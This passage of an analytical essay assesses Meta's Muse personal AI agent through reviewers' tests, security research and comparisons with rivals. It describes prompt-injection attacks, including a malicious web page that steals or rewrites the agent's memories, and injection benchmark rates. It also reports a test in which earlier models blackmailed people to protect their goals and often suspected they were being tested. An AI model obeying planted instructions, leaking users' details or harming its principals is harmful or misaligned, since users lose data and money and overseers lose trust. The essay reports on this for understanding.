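Users also can't judge everything Muse does. They leave when it is slow, dull or obviously wrong, but they are less likely to notice that it paid $40 too much for a flight or read more of their email than it needed to. An agent could do both regularly and still have excellent retention.

The figures support Gates on Muse's popularity, allowing for how new it is. Within six weeks it had reached more people than most new apps ever do, and it was keeping new users at a higher rate than the average of three well-known rivals. But 10 million people are only about one in 30 of the adults in the United States and Canada, and those who had set it up were probably keener on new technology than most. Their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how Muse would suit people who have never wanted an assistant, who make up a large part of the public that a consumer product has to win over.

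## What reviewers found when they used Muse

Most reviewers liked Muse. They found it easy to set up and useful for searching email and the web, but several had trouble using it to book or buy things, or became too nervous to go through with it.

One of the most favorable reviews was Tan's *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent* (2026) in the New York Times. Tan used Muse constantly for two weeks, gave it dozens of everyday tasks and found it more useful than any earlier AI app. *First Impression of Muse*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, covers only about a day of use just after the launch, but it describes in detail four attempted purchases, each of which ran into a problem.

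Stephen Radochia wrote *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026) for the technology site Android Authority in October. In November he compared Muse with the personal agents that OpenAI announced three weeks after Muse came out, in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Lance Ulanoff was enthusiastic in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*. Jonathan Bell was more sceptical in *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (2026), for the design magazine Wallpaper. He wrote on 28 November, after a couple of weeks with the app, that it had a reputation for butting in, being extremely deferential and creating busywork.

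| Reviewer | Time spent | Accounts connected | What worked | What failed or needed help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBI Deep Dives | About a day | Four Gmail accounts | Searching all the inboxes at once | Airbnb, jacket, Amazon and DoorDash orders |
| Tan | Two weeks | Bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs and Sheets, OpenTable, Ticketmaster | Groceries, dinner reservations, a call to an insurer | Purchases needed the reviewer's approval |
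| TechRadar | Under three weeks | Email | Finding a missed message | Ulanoff helped edit the reply |
| Radochia, October | One week | Gmail | News digests, finding a missed message | The first eBay search |
| Radochia, November | About six more weeks | Email | Trip planning, eBay searches, inbox checks | He didn't trust it to complete bookings |

### Email, calendars and a phone call

Reviewers most consistently praised Muse's work with email. Radochia gets many messages from PR agencies every day and wanted to see the ones offering products for review. Muse found an important one he had missed, and it keeps track of whether he has replied and what the agencies wrote back. Muse also found a message Ulanoff had overlooked and drafted a reply, which he helped edit before Muse sent it.

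The writer at MBI Deep Dives needed to know, for tax purposes, exactly when they had moved from Ithaca to Sacramento in 2023. A plane ticket would show the date, but the writer has four Gmail accounts and couldn't remember which one had it. Muse can search all four together, while Claude and ChatGPT had let the writer connect only one. The writer also told Muse to pick out the most important emails at 5 a.m. every day and send a reminder at 6 p.m. about any that still needed a reply. After one day, the writer couldn't yet tell how well that would work.

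If Muse flags an email that doesn't matter, the user loses only a few seconds. Overlooked emails are harder to notice, because someone who relies on Muse to find important messages won't see the ones it misses. To measure how often this happens, a reviewer would have to read the whole inbox and compare it with what Muse found. Neither Radochia nor MBI Deep Dives describes doing this.

Reviewers wrote less about calendars. Tan had Muse schedule meetings, and by November Radochia was getting gentle reminders about upcoming events, with suggestions he found useful for preparing. ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), a summary of a piece in Lenny's Newsletter, lists calendar management and a morning newsletter for the family among the tasks the original reviewer tried.

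The most striking success was a phone call that Tan asked Muse to make to Anthem, a dental insurer. Muse gave the member number, answered a security question and waited on hold, then connected Tan to a representative ten minutes after placing the call. Tan still had to do the talking but skipped the tedious wait. No ordinary app does this, which supports MBI Deep Dives' suggestion that AI companies concentrate too much on jobs that existing apps already do well.

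### Research and reminders

Radochia collects old electronics, such as Palm organisers and Apple PowerBooks, and asked Muse to search eBay twice a day for good deals. In the first list, some items were in bad condition and others didn't match what he wanted. He then told Muse to look only for items new in the box or in excellent condition, to sort by newest, and to show only fixed-price listings. He wrote that after that it worked perfectly and saved him a search that used to take 30 minutes a night.

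The correction was worth making because Muse could apply it to every later search. Even if Radochia had spent an hour explaining what he wanted, he would have made up the time in two evenings. Muse also looks for news stories on his interests every couple of hours, and he needed only a few messages to get a varied list.

MBI Deep Dives describes a less obvious mistake. When the writer asked Muse for the main points of a couple of podcasts, it drew on press coverage of the episodes instead of the conversations. When the writer told it to go through the podcast and find the ten most interesting quotations, it delivered them the next morning. The writer caught the problem by checking the answer's sources, but a less careful user might have missed it, because a summary based on press coverage can still read well.

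Elton Jones tested Muse for Tom's Guide in *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* and was amazed at how well it handled the tasks. He kept it on his iPhone but did not replace ChatGPT with it.

Muse's free allowance is 100 million tokens a week, and two reviewers reported how much of it they used. With his news and eBay searches running, Radochia used about 6% a day, or 42% a week, and in November he reported that he had never passed 50%. The writer at MBI Deep Dives used 81% in roughly a day of intensive testing. The allowance seems generous for regular background jobs, but someone who has Muse browse the web all day could use it up by the next morning.

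### Booking and buying

For its first purchase, MBI Deep Dives asked Muse to find an Airbnb near Mendocino, California, for eight adults over five nights in December. Muse opened the site, entered the dates and guest count, and returned a long block of text describing several options. The writer saw little benefit in this, because few people would book a family holiday from Muse's descriptions alone, and anyone who clicked through every option to compare them might as well have started in the Airbnb app.

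The writer told Muse to choose the first option anyway, then refused the payment because this was only a test. Muse then said it could not have finished the booking even with permission to pay, because Airbnb requires an account and it had no login. This information would have been more useful before the search.

The other three orders went wrong in different ways:

- **A winter jacket:** Muse suggested one from Patagonia at a discount, then reported that the discount had ended. The writer suspects that it had used a product list that shops update about once a day.
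- **Deodorant from Amazon:** Muse got as far as the payment, but with delivery about six days away. The writer checked Amazon's own app, found versions of the same product that would arrive in two days, and ordered there.
- **A Chipotle meal through DoorDash:** Muse tried to log in with the writer's Google account. Google asked the writer to confirm the attempt, and the login started again. After three rounds the writer gave up.

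The deodorant order is the most worrying of these because nothing looked wrong. Muse had found the right product and was waiting for approval. A shopper who trusted it would have approved the order without learning about the faster delivery. Asking for approval protects people from purchases they don't want, but it doesn't show them the better offers that Muse left out.

That test would probably end sooner today because Amazon has since blocked Muse, as *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess* (Bode, 2026) pointed out. The limitation also worries reviewers who like the app. According to The Week, which collected several reviews in October, *Zuckerberg’s ‘Tamagotchi-like’ AI could be Meta’s iPod moment* (Lee, 2026) said Zuckerberg had struck the right tone with Muse but warned that agents are only as good as the services they can reach.

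Other people had better results. Tan used Muse to order groceries and make dinner reservations. The Verge's tester found that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, according to a summary by AInauten. Preparation may explain some of the difference, since Tan had given Muse access to OpenTable and other accounts, while two of the four failures at MBI Deep Dives involved logins. Tan also had two weeks to learn which requests Muse handled well.

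Radochia remained wary of letting Muse spend his money. In October he was unsure how comfortable he was with an AI making purchases. By November Muse had planned his drive to Florida, with stops along the way and hotels within his budget, and he thought it had done an excellent job. He still wouldn't quite trust it to complete the bookings, so it sent him to the hotels' reservation pages. After one day, MBI Deep Dives reached a similar verdict and had no plans to use Muse for hotels, deliveries or shopping while the existing apps were easier.

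These opinions may not contradict Meta's report that shopping is the most common use of Muse, because people can shop with Muse without buying through it. Radochia, for example, bought a few things on eBay because of Muse's recommendations.

### Selling, bargaining and long-term goals

Meta advertises Muse as able to negotiate and sell as well as shop, but reviewers have published much less about negotiating and selling. MBI Deep Dives mentions that Muse can help people sell things on Facebook Marketplace, but the writer hadn't tried it. Muse did no bargaining on Tan's call to the insurer, since a human took over once the representative answered.

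These are harder tests than a search. A bad list of eBay results costs the user nothing, but an agent that opens a negotiation with the user's highest price can lose them money in one message. The other side may also refuse to deal with software. A convincing review would need to report the price before and after the negotiation, and the price a person could have got by making the same call.

The reviews came too early to show whether Muse helps people reach long-term goals. Lenny's Newsletter tried goal setting, but its review appeared on 16 September, when Muse had been out for eight days. That is long enough to see whether Muse can write a sensible training plan, but not whether it can get anyone to follow the plan until spring.

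### Old parts, put together well

Mete Polat, a product designer who has worked at Netflix and Peloton, sees nothing fundamentally new in Muse. He notes in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* (Polat, 2026) that OpenClaw and programmers' tools such as Codex and Claude Code could already control a browser, run scheduled jobs and work in the cloud. He thinks that six months earlier, anyone willing to tinker could have done everything Muse does.

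Despite his objection, Polat thinks Meta put the parts together in the right way, and that Muse may be the first agent to make sense to the average consumer. He counts about ten choices ChatGPT presents before a conversation begins, including which model to use, which project to work in and whether to run the job on the user's computer or in the cloud. Muse has one main chat and is built around an idea anyone can understand: a helper with its own computer.

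Other reviewers also found Muse easy to use. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Karissa Bell (2026) found after a few days that there was very little to learn. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026) called it the first Meta product in years that he really liked using. He considers OpenClaw and Instinct impressive but doubts that ordinary people would ever buy a Mac mini and set it up as a server to run an agent.

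Siegler gives much of the credit to two features. The Ideas tab suggests tasks based on the information Muse has about the user, which helps people who can't think what to ask. The connectors supply that information quickly, though there isn't one for Apple's Messages.

The reviewers disagree about some details. Radochia chose an orange cat called Lotus as his assistant's avatar and enjoys watching it type on a laptop, while Polat finds the avatars gimmicky, though he admits he isn't a typical user. Radochia also finds the Feed, a scrolling page of updates and reminders, useful, but Polat considers it redundant.

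The reply to the novelty objection works for Gates's claim, because he praised a product, not an invention. But Polat's explanation includes money as well as good design. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they charge heavy users, while Meta can give away a large allowance because advertising on its other apps pays for it. A rival with an equally simple app and a monthly fee might have made a much smaller impression. It is hard to tell from the reviews how much of the reviewers' pleasure comes from Meta's design and how much from the app being free.

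### Whether people need an agent at all

Many people may have lives too simple to need an agent. Someone with one email account, a regular job and few appointments might spend only minutes a week on the chores Muse can do. Jonathan Bell's complaint about busywork fits this objection. Siegler's praise for the Ideas tab also fits in a way, because people who need an app to suggest what to delegate may have few chores to hand over.

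About 2.5 million people used Muse on a given day in October, so many evidently find something for it to do. But most new users were no longer using it two weeks after installing it, and some may have left because they had run out of errands to give it.

Reviewers are poor judges of this question because Muse suits their lives unusually well. Radochia gets more PR email than he can read, and the writer at MBI Deep Dives has four inboxes and follows investment conferences. Few people have either problem. Tan's call to the insurer is much more ordinary, since almost anyone can end up on hold. But most people make such calls only a few times a year, so Muse could be valuable to them without becoming a daily habit.

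A different objection is that handing daily life over to an agent would not improve it, even for busy people. Moore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, accused Meta of wanting "to take the life out of your life". After Muse, Dots and an agent called Cue all came out in September, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 asked in *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026) whether people are gaining freedom or a new job managing their agents.

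How useful Muse is depends on the chore. Few people would miss waiting on hold, but the writer at MBI Deep Dives usually opens DoorDash without knowing what to order and decides by browsing. An agent that needs a decision first gets in the way. Radochia has Muse do his eBay searches, which bored him, so he has more time for the part he enjoys, looking through the results.

The worry that supervising Muse becomes a new job is harder to dismiss. Radochia had to correct the eBay search, MBI Deep Dives had to correct the podcast summary, and someone has to check every purchase. Supervision can shrink to almost nothing for a repeated task, but for a single purchase it can easily take longer than ordering by hand, as it did with the Chipotle order. People who use Muse mostly for regular chores will therefore tend to think much better of it than people who use it for occasional shopping.

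According to The Week, Reece Rogers of WIRED found Muse's browsing "genuinely impressive" but began to wonder whether it served more to collect information about him than to help him.

### Muse and its rivals on the same tasks

No published test appears to have given Muse and its rivals the same long list of errands and counted how many each completed. Existing comparisons are small and mostly informal.

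Radochia had both Muse and his Dot (OpenAI's name for a single agent) search eBay, check his email and plan the drive to Florida. The Dot did as well as Muse on the first two tasks and produced a different but reasonable plan for the third. He gave no scores, but he considered the Dot more versatile because it could manage his existing ChatGPT projects and reach him by ordinary text message.

He still decided to stay with Muse for now, largely because it was free and Dots required a $100 monthly subscription. He acknowledged that this price difference skewed his view. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had since opened Dots to people who pay $20 a month. His comparison therefore supports the claim that Muse was better value in November, but not that it was the more capable agent.

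MBI Deep Dives compared Muse with Instinct on two requests and found Muse much faster. Instinct took an hour to answer the Airbnb query and eight minutes to respond about DoorDash. It also had many of the same problems as Muse with finishing orders. The speed difference is large enough to be believable, but it may be due more to Meta's supply of computers than to the design of either agent.

Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Meta Muse with 5 everyday prompts* is closer to a formal contest, but five prompts are too few to show much about which product is better. If two products were equally good and there were no ties, one would win by at least four to one in 37.5% of such contests. Short prompts also test how well a program answers rather than whether an agent finishes the job, which is harder to judge.

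Small numbers limit the favourable reviews in the same way. An agent that failed 26% of the time would still complete ten tasks in a row about once in 20 attempts (0.74^10), so even if Muse handled all ten of Jones's tasks without a fault, its failure rate could be high enough to make it maddening to use. The reviewers also chose the tasks, and people writing about an agent naturally try the things it is supposed to do.

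A useful comparison would need perhaps 200 errands, including some with traps such as an expired discount or a sold-out hotel. Testers would give every agent the same errands in the same week, with the same accounts connected, then check what arrived, what it cost and how often a person had to step in. The test would be expensive, and its results would soon be out of date because the companies keep changing their models.

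Reviewers usually found some use for Muse in their first few weeks with it. Their reviews are much weaker evidence on Siegler's question of whether Meta can keep people using it. Radochia, one of the few reviewers to report back later, was still using Muse for eBay and email about six weeks after his first review.

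## Privacy, security and mistakes

When Gates praised Muse in October, it had no published record of independent safety testing like the crash tests that help reviewers judge a new car. Many people had found it pleasant and useful for errands over a few weeks, but that much use could easily miss an agent's most serious failures, which are rare and may go unnoticed by the person they harm. Calling Muse great at that point meant assuming that such failures would be few.

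### Why a personal agent is exposed

Muse holds private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send messages or spend money. Together, these abilities may allow a stranger who can influence what Muse reads to make it reveal private data. The programmer Simon Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta".

Meta can't remove any of the three without spoiling the product, because an agent that never reads strangers' web pages can't find a hotel. It can limit them, though, and Muse's access to email starts as read-only, according to The Next Web. But people who want Muse to answer their email have to give it more access, and a program that can open web pages can also send information to those pages.

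Suppose someone asks Muse to turn an online pancake recipe into a shopping list. As a joke, the recipe's author has added a line telling any AI that reads the page to put a pineapple on the list. This line is a harmless prompt injection. A person would laugh and ignore it, but an agent might add the pineapple.

A model working out what to buy for a recipe can't ignore all instructions on web pages, because the recipe is made of instructions. "Add two eggs" affects what the user needs to buy, while the similar-looking "add a pineapple" doesn't. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

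Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), a group from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments' AI institutes, studied prompt injections that are hidden from the user. People usually see only an agent's final reply, so an attack can succeed in the earlier steps and leave the reply looking normal. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure.

### How often injections succeed

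Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) compares Meta's models with three rivals on two tests. In the first, AgentDojo, an agent does simulated jobs, such as handling email or bank payments, while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The second comes from Gray Swan, a company that invites the public to attack AI agents. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes the company's Arena as the world's largest public platform for such attacks.

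The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | AgentDojo | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 (April 2026) | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3% | 1.0% |

In about three months, Meta went from far behind its rivals to roughly level with the best. It also tested the model without any surrounding defences, and Muse adds several, so the app should do better than these figures.

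Still, an attack that works 0.7% of the time can be profitable, because a criminal can repeat it and target many people at once. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.7% of the time, 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.993^100). If 100,000 agents opened the same malicious page and 0.7% of them obeyed it, the attacker would control about 700. These figures are not forecasts, because real attempts are rarely independent and Muse's other defences would stop some of them.

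Attackers can also use methods that a benchmark doesn't include. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at resisting attacks that testers had already tried. It warned that real attackers would look for the new version's own weaknesses, and advised evaluators to design attacks for each system they test. Some of Meta's improvement may therefore be specific to familiar kinds of attack. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the best models in some situations, such as when the planted instructions were in files.

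Neither test closely resembles an agent browsing the open web. An internal test Meta used in April came closer, planting injections in long research tasks. The first Muse Spark resisted the injections better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The app launched on a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3, for which Meta doesn't appear to have published comparable results.

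### The people behind some of Muse's calls

On 16 September, eight days after the American launch, Meta announced that more people could use Muse to call businesses. It was also testing an unannounced feature internally, in which contractors placed some of the calls, according to internal posts that Reuters saw and described in KSL's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Meta had turned the feature on for half of its employees, who could opt out.

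Meta had a practical reason for using people to make calls. One employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that Muse was AI. A vice president at MSL wrote that having people make the calls could raise the success rate to 95–98% in some tests. She said the AI's rate was lower but didn't give a figure.

Many of the objections concerned privacy. One tester shared information assuming that software would handle it, and learned only after the call that the caller was human, according to a post quoted in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026). Meta told employees that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe. An employee replied that training isn't a security mechanism.

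The employee had a point, because although Muse can sign in to a website without seeing the password, a person who has to answer an insurer's security question needs to know the answer. Another employee warned that Meta was "one bug away" from passing callers information they didn't need. A third had asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill, and learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference.

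The vice president acknowledged that starting the test without proper disclosure "was a miss" and said Meta had temporarily withdrawn the feature. She apologised for the racist reference and promised that the contractor would not work on Meta projects again. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company would release the feature only when it was ready, with proper disclosures. He didn't specify what those disclosures would be or who would receive them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*).

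These posts document a test on employees, but they don't show that contractors placed calls for the public or for reviewers, and Koebler could not establish how often Meta routed calls to people. The test makes some praise harder to interpret. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote on X that Muse had got through a phone menu, waited on hold and solved his problem with a company's representative. Half of Meta's employees had access to the human callers around that time, so readers couldn't tell from his post whether the AI or a person had spoken to the representative.

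In 2015 Meta began testing a similar assistant in Messenger, called M, which relied on human helpers. M never automated more than about 30% of its work, according to Stanciuc, and Meta closed it in 2018. Muse's reviewers watched it search, browse and fill in forms on its own, so it is much more capable than M was. Phone calls may be the part of the job where AI is still least welcome.

### Flaws that researchers found

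Meta hurried to fix a serious flaw in Muse just before its release, and outside researchers have reported other serious flaws at least three times since.

Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work at NASA and the National Security Agency, disclosed the first flaw on 21 September. It was in the Mac app, which Meta had released four days earlier, and it let malicious software already running on the Mac take control of the user's Muse session. With permission, the app can read a user's local files, messages and notes. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona.

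Meta fixed the app within a day. David Singleton of MSL stressed that attackers could not exploit the flaw remotely. That makes it less serious, since malicious software on a Mac can already do a lot of damage. Wardle answered that criminals can trick people into running a harmful command themselves. The flaw also let an intruder on one computer reach the owner's phone.

Later that week, The Information reported that another researcher had found a flaw that could let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. The researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) relays that Meta was adding a clearer warning inside Muse, and The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) also describes stronger alerts.

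The security firm NebuSec reported the most serious findings on 20 November. Its researchers built a malicious web page that, once Muse opened it, could copy a user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without Muse asking the user to approve anything. By combining this with other flaws, they took full control of the virtual machine, including its saved files, the credentials for connected accounts, and Sentinel, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

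The page could also change Muse's memories, which may be worse than copying them because Muse acts on its notes for months. A false note about the user's preferred hotel would be a nuisance, but one about where to send the rent could be very costly.

NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory and did not reach other users' machines or the server they share. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every weakness before the work was published. Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented, and it is unknown whether anyone else had already used the flaws.

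These findings also show the limits of the injection benchmarks. Wardle's attack didn't need to fool the AI model, so even a model with a perfect score on AgentDojo would not have prevented it. NebuSec said that its attack succeeded even though each of Muse's controls worked as designed, which suggests that the attack exploited gaps between the controls.

### Leaks and mistakes without an attacker

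An agent can also reveal too much while doing an ordinary job. Suppose a user has told Muse that they have diabetes. Mentioning this might help when Muse books a restaurant, but telling a prospective landlord would be a serious breach of privacy. The agent has to determine which details each task needs.

In April, Meta used a test called CIMemories to measure this judgement in the first Muse Spark. The model disclosed 78.3% of users' personal details in at least one inappropriate context. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, at 82.9%, while GPT-5.4 disclosed only 5.1%. The measure is deliberately harsh, because a single lapse counts. Muse Spark also did well at including details a task needed, so it may have disclosed too much in general. The result is old, but Meta's July summary of its newer model doesn't include the test.

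Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the government AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore, also examined leaks in 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and web automation. All the requests were innocent, whereas most earlier research focused on attackers.

Meta has also tested its models on SAVE-Bench, a benchmark it developed to score whether an agent avoids doing harm and warns the user when a task contains a hidden hazard or a careless instruction. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90.7% on 107 cases with a single user instruction, ahead of all three rivals. When it recognised a hazard, it avoided the harmful action 98% of the time, so its failures came mostly from not recognising hazards.

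In a harder version, where the agent could discuss the job with a simulated user over several messages, Muse Spark 1.1 scored only 35.3%. That was still the highest score of the four models, and this version had just 23 tasks, all in programming. But people also have long conversations with Muse. An agent that overlooks a problem won't mention it when asking for approval, so the user may approve the mistake.

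Another test examines whether an agent would turn against the people it works for. The model manages email at an imaginary company and can protect its goals only by doing harm, such as blackmail. The first Muse Spark did harm in 47.7% of runs and version 1.1 in 1.1%. However, Muse Spark 1.1 indicated in 75% of its runs that it suspected a test. In the remaining runs, the rate of harm was 4.1%. The situation is too contrived for these rates to predict what Muse would do with a real inbox, but the rate fell sharply between April and July by either measure.

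### Businesses, employers and regulators

Some businesses don't want agents as customers. Amazon has blocked Muse, and Resy has threatened to delete accounts. Losing a Resy account could harm a user even if Muse did exactly what it was told. Meta can't prevent that through training, because Resy decides which accounts to delete.

A worker can connect a company email account to Muse without telling their employer. Muse shows the worker a record of what it has done, but Columbus found no equivalent for the employer's security staff. If the worker gives Muse an API key, a kind of password for software, monitoring tools that watch only for the usual sign-in permissions won't detect the connection. When Columbus had Muse add a row to a live Google spreadsheet, it took nine seconds, which leaves little time to stop a mistake.

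Regulators gained more influence over Muse when Meta announced its European release. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $8 billion for Meta.

### Muse against an agent people install themselves

Meta put safety and privacy at the centre of the launch, according to Associated Press' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), and described Muse as "a secure, private personal AI agent". Sheasha defended the design more modestly, writing that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but that Meta's safety systems should make them much less frequent and less damaging.

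Enthusiasts who install OpenClaw on their own computers have to decide what it can access, protect their own passwords and install security updates. Even experts get this wrong, as Summer Yue did when OpenClaw deleted her inbox. With Muse, Meta has already made many of these decisions, and it can fix a flaw for everyone at once.

Some of the evidence supports Meta. The company took no more than a day to fix the flaw Wardle found, and NebuSec compromised everything inside a virtual machine but did not break out of it. A similar attack on an agent running on a family laptop might expose everything on that laptop, and the owner would have to hear about the fix and install it.

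But a careful enthusiast who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer, with a new email account and no access to a bank, would have much less to lose than a Muse user who has connected everything. Millions of similar machines in Meta's data centres are also a far more attractive target than one home computer. The flaw that Meta fixed just before the launch could have exposed the company's internal databases, a danger that a privately run agent doesn't create. The Mac app also brings back some of the risks of running an agent at home.

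No published test appears to have subjected Muse and OpenClaw to the same attacks. Muse is probably safer for someone who would otherwise install OpenClaw with its default settings. But most people who downloaded Muse would probably never have installed OpenClaw. If they would otherwise have had no agent, Muse has added to their risk, however well Meta designed it.

### Whether to trust Meta

Until Meta releases Confidential VM, Muse's users have to decide how much to trust the company's word, and its record is a reason to be cautious. In 2019 Meta agreed to pay $5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order and misled users about their control over personal information. In August 2026, two weeks before Muse came out, Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement over child safety allegations. Axios reported that the terms include daily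 time limits for teenagers and a ban on overnight use.

The August settlement is only indirectly relevant to Muse, because the allegations concerned other products and Meta offers Muse only to adults. Agreeing to settle also doesn't prove that every allegation was true. But both settlements came with obligations to other parties, and Meta can't drop those as easily as it could drop its own policies, such as its promise about Muse and advertising.

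The test of human callers is more direct evidence, though it concerns a single feature. Meta passed personal requests to contractors without telling at least one tester beforehand. It let employees criticise the decision strongly and withdrew the feature after they did, so its internal checks seem to have worked, but later than they should have.

### The missing error rate

Meta doesn't appear to have published Muse's error rate on real tasks, the number of wrong purchases or misdirected messages, or the share of prompt injections that get past Sentinel. No independent audit of the finished app seems to be public.

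Reviewers haven't had Muse long enough to show that it rarely makes serious mistakes. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000, a tester would have to see it complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without a serious mistake (0.999^3000 is about 5%). At ten tasks a day, that would take 300 days, and Muse has been available for about three months.

Meta has enough daily users to gather 3,000 tasks within minutes. Finding out which ones went wrong would take longer, because users often don't notice mistakes. Meta could ask a random sample of users for permission to have auditors compare their finished tasks with their original requests. The auditors would need to decide beforehand what counts as a serious mistake and report results for purchases, messages and bookings separately, because an agent could be excellent at one and poor at another.

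The closest thing to a public success rate on a real errand is currently the 95% to 98% figure in Meta's internal posts about phone calls, but human callers made those calls.

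## Whether Muse was first: ChatGPT, OpenClaw, Instinct and Dots

Gates claimed both that Muse is truly great and that no earlier consumer AI product was. One truly great earlier product would disprove the second claim.

The two claims are also hard to defend together, because Gates is right only if some reasonable standard of greatness includes Muse and excludes every earlier product. Someone who sets a high standard can exclude ChatGPT because it gets facts wrong, but then has to explain why Muse qualifies without a published error rate. Muse easily meets a lower standard, but so do several older products.

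### What the words could mean

"Consumer" could mean that a company offers the product to private individuals, or that people with no technical training can use it. ChatGPT meets both conditions. Anyone can download OpenClaw, but setting it up takes some technical skill.

"AI product" is a looser term. At its broadest, it covers anything that depends on machine learning, including a spam filter. Many people now use it only for programs built on language models, and Gates may have meant only agents.

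"Truly great" could describe a product that many people keep using, one that does its job unusually well, or one that changes how people live. Use is the easiest of these to measure. There is no good published measure of Muse's quality, and it was too new to have changed many lives when Gates praised it.

| What Gates may have meant by a great consumer AI product | Best earlier candidate | Was Muse first? |
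|---|---|---|
| Anything that relies on AI and has a huge, loyal audience | Recommendation feeds | No |
| A program built on a language model that has a huge, loyal audience | ChatGPT | No |
| An agent that does errands well for people without technical training | The agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 | Depends on how good that agent was |
| An agent that works around the clock for millions of ordinary people | Instinct | Probably, at least outside China |
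| A product that Gates personally finds great | Only Gates can say | A matter of taste |

### Feeds and voice assistants

AI reached consumers long before ChatGPT, through the recommendation systems that choose videos on TikTok and posts on Instagram by predicting what each person will watch or click. If steady use by billions of people makes a consumer AI product great, Meta had one years before Muse. But most people don't think of a feed as an AI product, and many regret the time they spend on one.

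Voice assistants are a closer comparison. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon followed with Alexa in 2014. Siri could send a text message or add an appointment when asked aloud, so consumer software has been acting on people's behalf for about 15 years. But people mostly used these assistants for timers, music and the weather, and early versions of Siri were poor at conversation. Siegler thinks making a great product in this category has historically been very hard.

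### ChatGPT's claim to have been first

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that about two months later it had more than 100 million monthly users, a number it reached much sooner than TikTok or Instagram (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gates says A.I. like ChatGPT is 'every bit as important'*). The bank's analysts, who had followed the internet for 20 years, wrote that "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app".

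Early ChatGPT often gave wrong answers, and people frequently couldn't access it. The investor Elad Gil argued that a product clearly meets a need if everybody keeps using it even though it is always broken. That is a good reason to think people wanted ChatGPT, but a weaker reason to call it a great product.

By October 2025, ChatGPT's audience had grown to 800 million people a week, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2026 OpenAI said that more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about money, according to Data Phoenix. That group alone is about 20 times the number of people who had set up Muse by 21 October.

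Even Senra, whose account of Muse was friendly, acknowledged that ChatGPT came earlier. He titled his podcast interview with Wang "Creating Muse: The Fastest-Growing AI Product Since ChatGPT", as ifeng noted.

A defender of Gates could answer that a huge audience may not care much about the product it uses. Polat quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who described ChatGPT's use as "a mile wide but an inch deep", and adds that most ordinary consumers don't pay even $20 a month for AI. Somebody who asks a chatbot two questions a week may find it useful without thinking it great. But the same objection may apply to Muse, given its two-week retention and the lack of subscriber figures.

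Gates has been an enthusiastic user of chatbots. In the August interview highlights from Bishop and Cook, he said he was "shocked by ChatGPT" and equally shocked by Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. He described wanting to understand sodium batteries at three in the morning and finding no reason to go to sleep. He also pastes his debates with ChatGPT and Claude into long messages to the people he works with on malaria and nutrition. The same month, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that technology had truly stunned him three times, the first in 1980. Muse could not have been one of them because it came out in September.

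Gates loses sleep over chatbots, so it is odd that he says the first truly great consumer AI product arrived in September 2026. He may think of ChatGPT as astonishing technology inside an ordinary product. He said in August that he was amazed that a statistical machine had essentially learned to read, which is praise for the model more than for the app.

### Answering and acting

The best defence of Gates's claim is that an agent carries out tasks rather than just answering questions, as a chatbot does. Someone who thinks an AI product should complete tasks could admire ChatGPT and still say that nothing before Muse was truly great.

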